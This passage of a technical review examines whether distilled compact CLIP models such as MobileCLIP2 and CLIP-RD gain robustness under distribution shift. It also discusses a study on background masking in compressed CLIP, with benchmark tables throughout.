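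Chung and colleagues also tested the ViT-B/16 students on ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted ImageNet photos. CLIP-RD made fewer errors than CLIP-KD across the categories of corruption. However, it also made 4 percent fewer errors on clean images, and the study plots corruption errors only relative to CLIP-KD's. The lower relative error therefore doesn't prove that corruption reduces CLIP-RD's accuracy less.

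The results on the variants also show no sign of extra robustness from distillation. The odds of a correct answer fall from ImageNet to the average of the three variants by a factor of 1.06 for the student trained without a teacher, 1.06 for CLIP-KD and 1.08 for CLIP-RD. The study omits ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, two of the variants on which larger backbones gain most.

### MobileCLIP2 and its predecessors

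Distillation has produced compact models that match much larger ones trained in the ordinary way. TinyCLIP, an early example, removes parts of a trained CLIP model and trains the rest to imitate the original's image-text similarities. MobileCLIP, which Apple designed for phones, learns from two ViT-L/14 teachers. Vasu and colleagues computed the teachers' vectors in advance and stored them with the images and captions, so distillation takes no more time per training step than ordinary training.

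MobileCLIP2 trains its student on DFN images, using two ViT-L/14 teachers that were also trained on DFN data. Its loss has no ordinary CLIP term, so the student learns which caption fits an image only from the teachers.

Faghri and colleagues report an average over six shifted test sets, the five usual variants plus ImageNet-O. The table combines their scores with those of Vasu and colleagues for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and LAION's ViT-bigG/14.

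| Model | Image-encoder parameters | ImageNet | Six shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyCLIP-40M/32 | 40 million | 59.8 | 46.5 |
| MobileCLIP-S0 | 11 million | 67.8 | 55.1 |
| MobileCLIP2-S0 | 11 million | 71.5 | 57.6 |
| MobileCLIP2-S2 | 36 million | 77.2 | 64.7 |
| MobileCLIP2-B (a ViT-B/16) | 86 million | 79.4 | 66.4 |
| MobileCLIP2-S3 | 125 million | 80.7 | 68.9 |
| OpenAI ResNet-50 | 38 million | 59.8 | 45.1 |
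| DataComp ViT-B/32 | 86 million | 69.2 | 55.2 |
| DFN ViT-B/16 | 86 million | 76.2 | 62.3 |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 304 million | 75.5 | 64.9 |
| DFN ViT-L/14 | 304 million | 81.4 | 68.8 |
| LAION-2B ViT-bigG/14 | 1,845 million | 80.1 | 69.1 |

MobileCLIP2-S2 is as accurate under shift as OpenAI's ViT-L/14 with about an eighth as many image-encoder parameters, and MobileCLIP2-S3 is within 0.2 points of ViT-bigG/14 with a fifteenth as many. Both small models are slightly more accurate on ImageNet than the large models they are compared with, so they do a little worse under shift than their ImageNet accuracy would suggest. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of distillation, because the S models also have better training data and a different architecture, which combines convolution with attention.

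Including ImageNet-O in the average makes the smallest models look better than they are. From MobileCLIP-B to MobileCLIP-S0, accuracy on ImageNet-A falls from 58.7 to 26.5 percent, while on ImageNet-O it rises from 41.4 to 53.8 percent. The average of all six sets falls by 10.5 points, but it falls by 15 points if ImageNet-O is left out.

### Accuracy or effective robustness

Comparing models with the same architecture and image collection isolates the effect of the teachers better. All the models below trained on about 13 billion samples, and the teacher-trained ones also used synthetic captions.

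| Training | ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, ViT-L/14 | Gap | Six shifted sets, ViT-B/16 | Six shifted sets, ViT-L/14 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataComp, captions only | 73.5 | 79.2 | 5.7 | 60.8 | 67.9 | 7.1 |
| DataComp with teachers | 76.8 | 79.5 | 2.7 | 65.6 | 69.9 | 4.3 |
| DFN, captions only | 76.2 | 81.4 | 5.2 | 62.3 | 68.8 | 6.5 |
| DFN with teachers | 79.4 | 81.9 | 2.5 | 66.4 | 70.2 | 3.8 |

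With both datasets, the teachers halve the gap between the backbones on ImageNet and narrow it by about 40 percent under distribution shift. This may be partly because the teachers were ViT-L/14 models, so the larger student had little to learn from them.

Very small students seem unable to learn as much as larger ones. In short training runs by Vasu and colleagues, using teachers and synthetic captions together raised the ImageNet accuracy of a ViT-T/16 by 11 points, from 32.9 to 44.1 percent, and that of a ViT-B/16 by 17 points, from 44.5 to 61.7 percent.

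Whether the teachers raise effective robustness depends on the baseline. On the five usual variants, the DataComp ViT-B/16 averages 64.4 percent without teachers and 70.4 percent with them. Its effective robustness relative to models trained on ImageNet rises from 31.5 to 34.5 points. But the line fitted to LAION-trained CLIP models predicts 4.7 of the 6 points from the higher ImageNet accuracy alone. The remaining 1.3 points are within the usual scatter around that line.

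The smaller MobileCLIP models show no sign of inheriting more:

| Student | ImageNet | Five variants | Expected from the CLIP line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileCLIP-S0 | 67.8 | 55.3 | 56.3 | −1.0 |
| MobileCLIP-S1 | 72.6 | 62.7 | 62.9 | −0.2 |
| MobileCLIP-S2 | 74.4 | 66.4 | 65.5 | +0.9 |
| MobileCLIP-B | 76.8 | 70.4 | 68.9 | +1.5 |

The two teachers lie 2.5 and 4.3 points above the line, higher than any of these students. A more robust teacher also does not reliably produce a more robust student. Vasu and colleagues trained the same ViT-B/16 with different teachers. The student of LAION's ViT-bigG/14 scored 42.6 percent on the six shifted sets and the student of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scored 42.7, although the teachers themselves score 69.1 and 64.9.

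So distillation mainly raises accuracy, and any further gain in robustness is small. The newer models show the same pattern. MobileCLIP2-B is 2.6 points more accurate than MobileCLIP-B on ImageNet but only 0.8 points more on the six shifted sets. Faghri and colleagues acknowledge that their DFN-based training set is biased towards zero-shot classification, and ImageNet in particular.

### Camera traps and satellite images

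The published averages don't show whether MobileCLIP2-B does better or worse than the ordinary DFN ViT-B/16 on iWildCam or FMoW. Faghri and colleagues report a mean over the 38 datasets of the OpenCLIP evaluation, which include both. MobileCLIP2-B averages 65.8 and the DFN model averages 60.9, but a 5-point gain on both iWildCam and FMoW would account for less than 0.3 points of that difference.

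The gains may also differ between camera traps and satellite images. MobileCLIP2's images and teachers both come from DFN, and the ordinary DFN ViT-B/16 did well zero-shot on camera traps but poorly on satellite images.

Chung and colleagues give separate scores for two sets of images taken from above. On EuroSAT, the ViT-B/16 student scores 19.1 percent without a teacher, 28.1 with CLIP-KD and 34.8 with CLIP-RD, while the teacher scores 41.3. On RESISC45, which contains aerial scenes, the scores in the same order are 33.0, 46.9, 48.7 and 63.2. Distillation can therefore help on images unlike everyday photos. But neither test has a shift in time or region like FMoW's, so the gains show only that the student recognises land use better.

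### Compressing a model by hiding the background

A different way to reduce the computation CLIP needs is to keep the trained model and discard some of its image tokens. Zawish and Davy (2026), in *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP*, tested whether discarding the background would also make the model more robust. Their method groups an image's patches into three clusters, takes one cluster to be the object, blacks out the other two and processes the masked image again with half the tokens.

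The table shows results for a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any of a dataset's groups, such as water birds on land. FastV, the comparison method, drops the tokens that receive the least attention and does not hide anything.

| Dataset | Misleading cue | Full model | FastV | Background hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | land or water behind the bird | 50.8 | 59.3 | 67.3 |
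| UrbanCars | scenery around the car | 22.8 | 26.2 | 40.3 |
| CelebA | gender, visible in the face | 79.6 | 75.6 | 64.7 |
| MetaShifts | 11 kinds of surroundings | 86.7 | 87.8 | 52.2 |
| ImageNet-9 | backgrounds swapped at random | 87.5 | 85.3 | 26.3 |

Hiding the background helps on Waterbirds and UrbanCars, where a stable background misleads the model. It sharply lowers accuracy on the other datasets, probably in part because the mask often removes some of the object. Average accuracy across the study's eight datasets fell from 79.9 to 48.2 percent.

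Zawish and Davy explain the successes by measuring how similar each patch is to a text such as "a photo of a bird". On Waterbirds and UrbanCars, background patches are more similar to the text than object patches are. On seven of the eight datasets, the sign of this difference predicted whether masking would help. But where they expected a misleading background, they defined the object as the cluster least similar to the text, and they reversed the rule for datasets such as CelebA. The sign therefore follows largely from their expectations. The higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is better evidence that the background misleads CLIP.

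Their tests on six CLIP models, from ViT-B/32 to ViT-H/14, do not establish that small models depend more on backgrounds. On Waterbirds, masking beats FastV by 26 and 28 points for the two ViT-B/32 models, but by only 2 for ViT-B/16 and by 1 and 7 for the two ViT-L/14 models. For ViT-H/14, masking does 33 points worse than FastV. The large gaps for ViT-B/32 could mean that it relies heavily on the background, or that FastV hurts it more by leaving it only half of its 49 tokens. On UrbanCars, the largest model gains most from masking.

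All six are ordinary CLIP models, so the study does not test whether a distilled student inherits its teacher's reliance on backgrounds. Such a test would use photos like CounterAnimal's to compare a student with an undistilled model that has the same architecture and training images.
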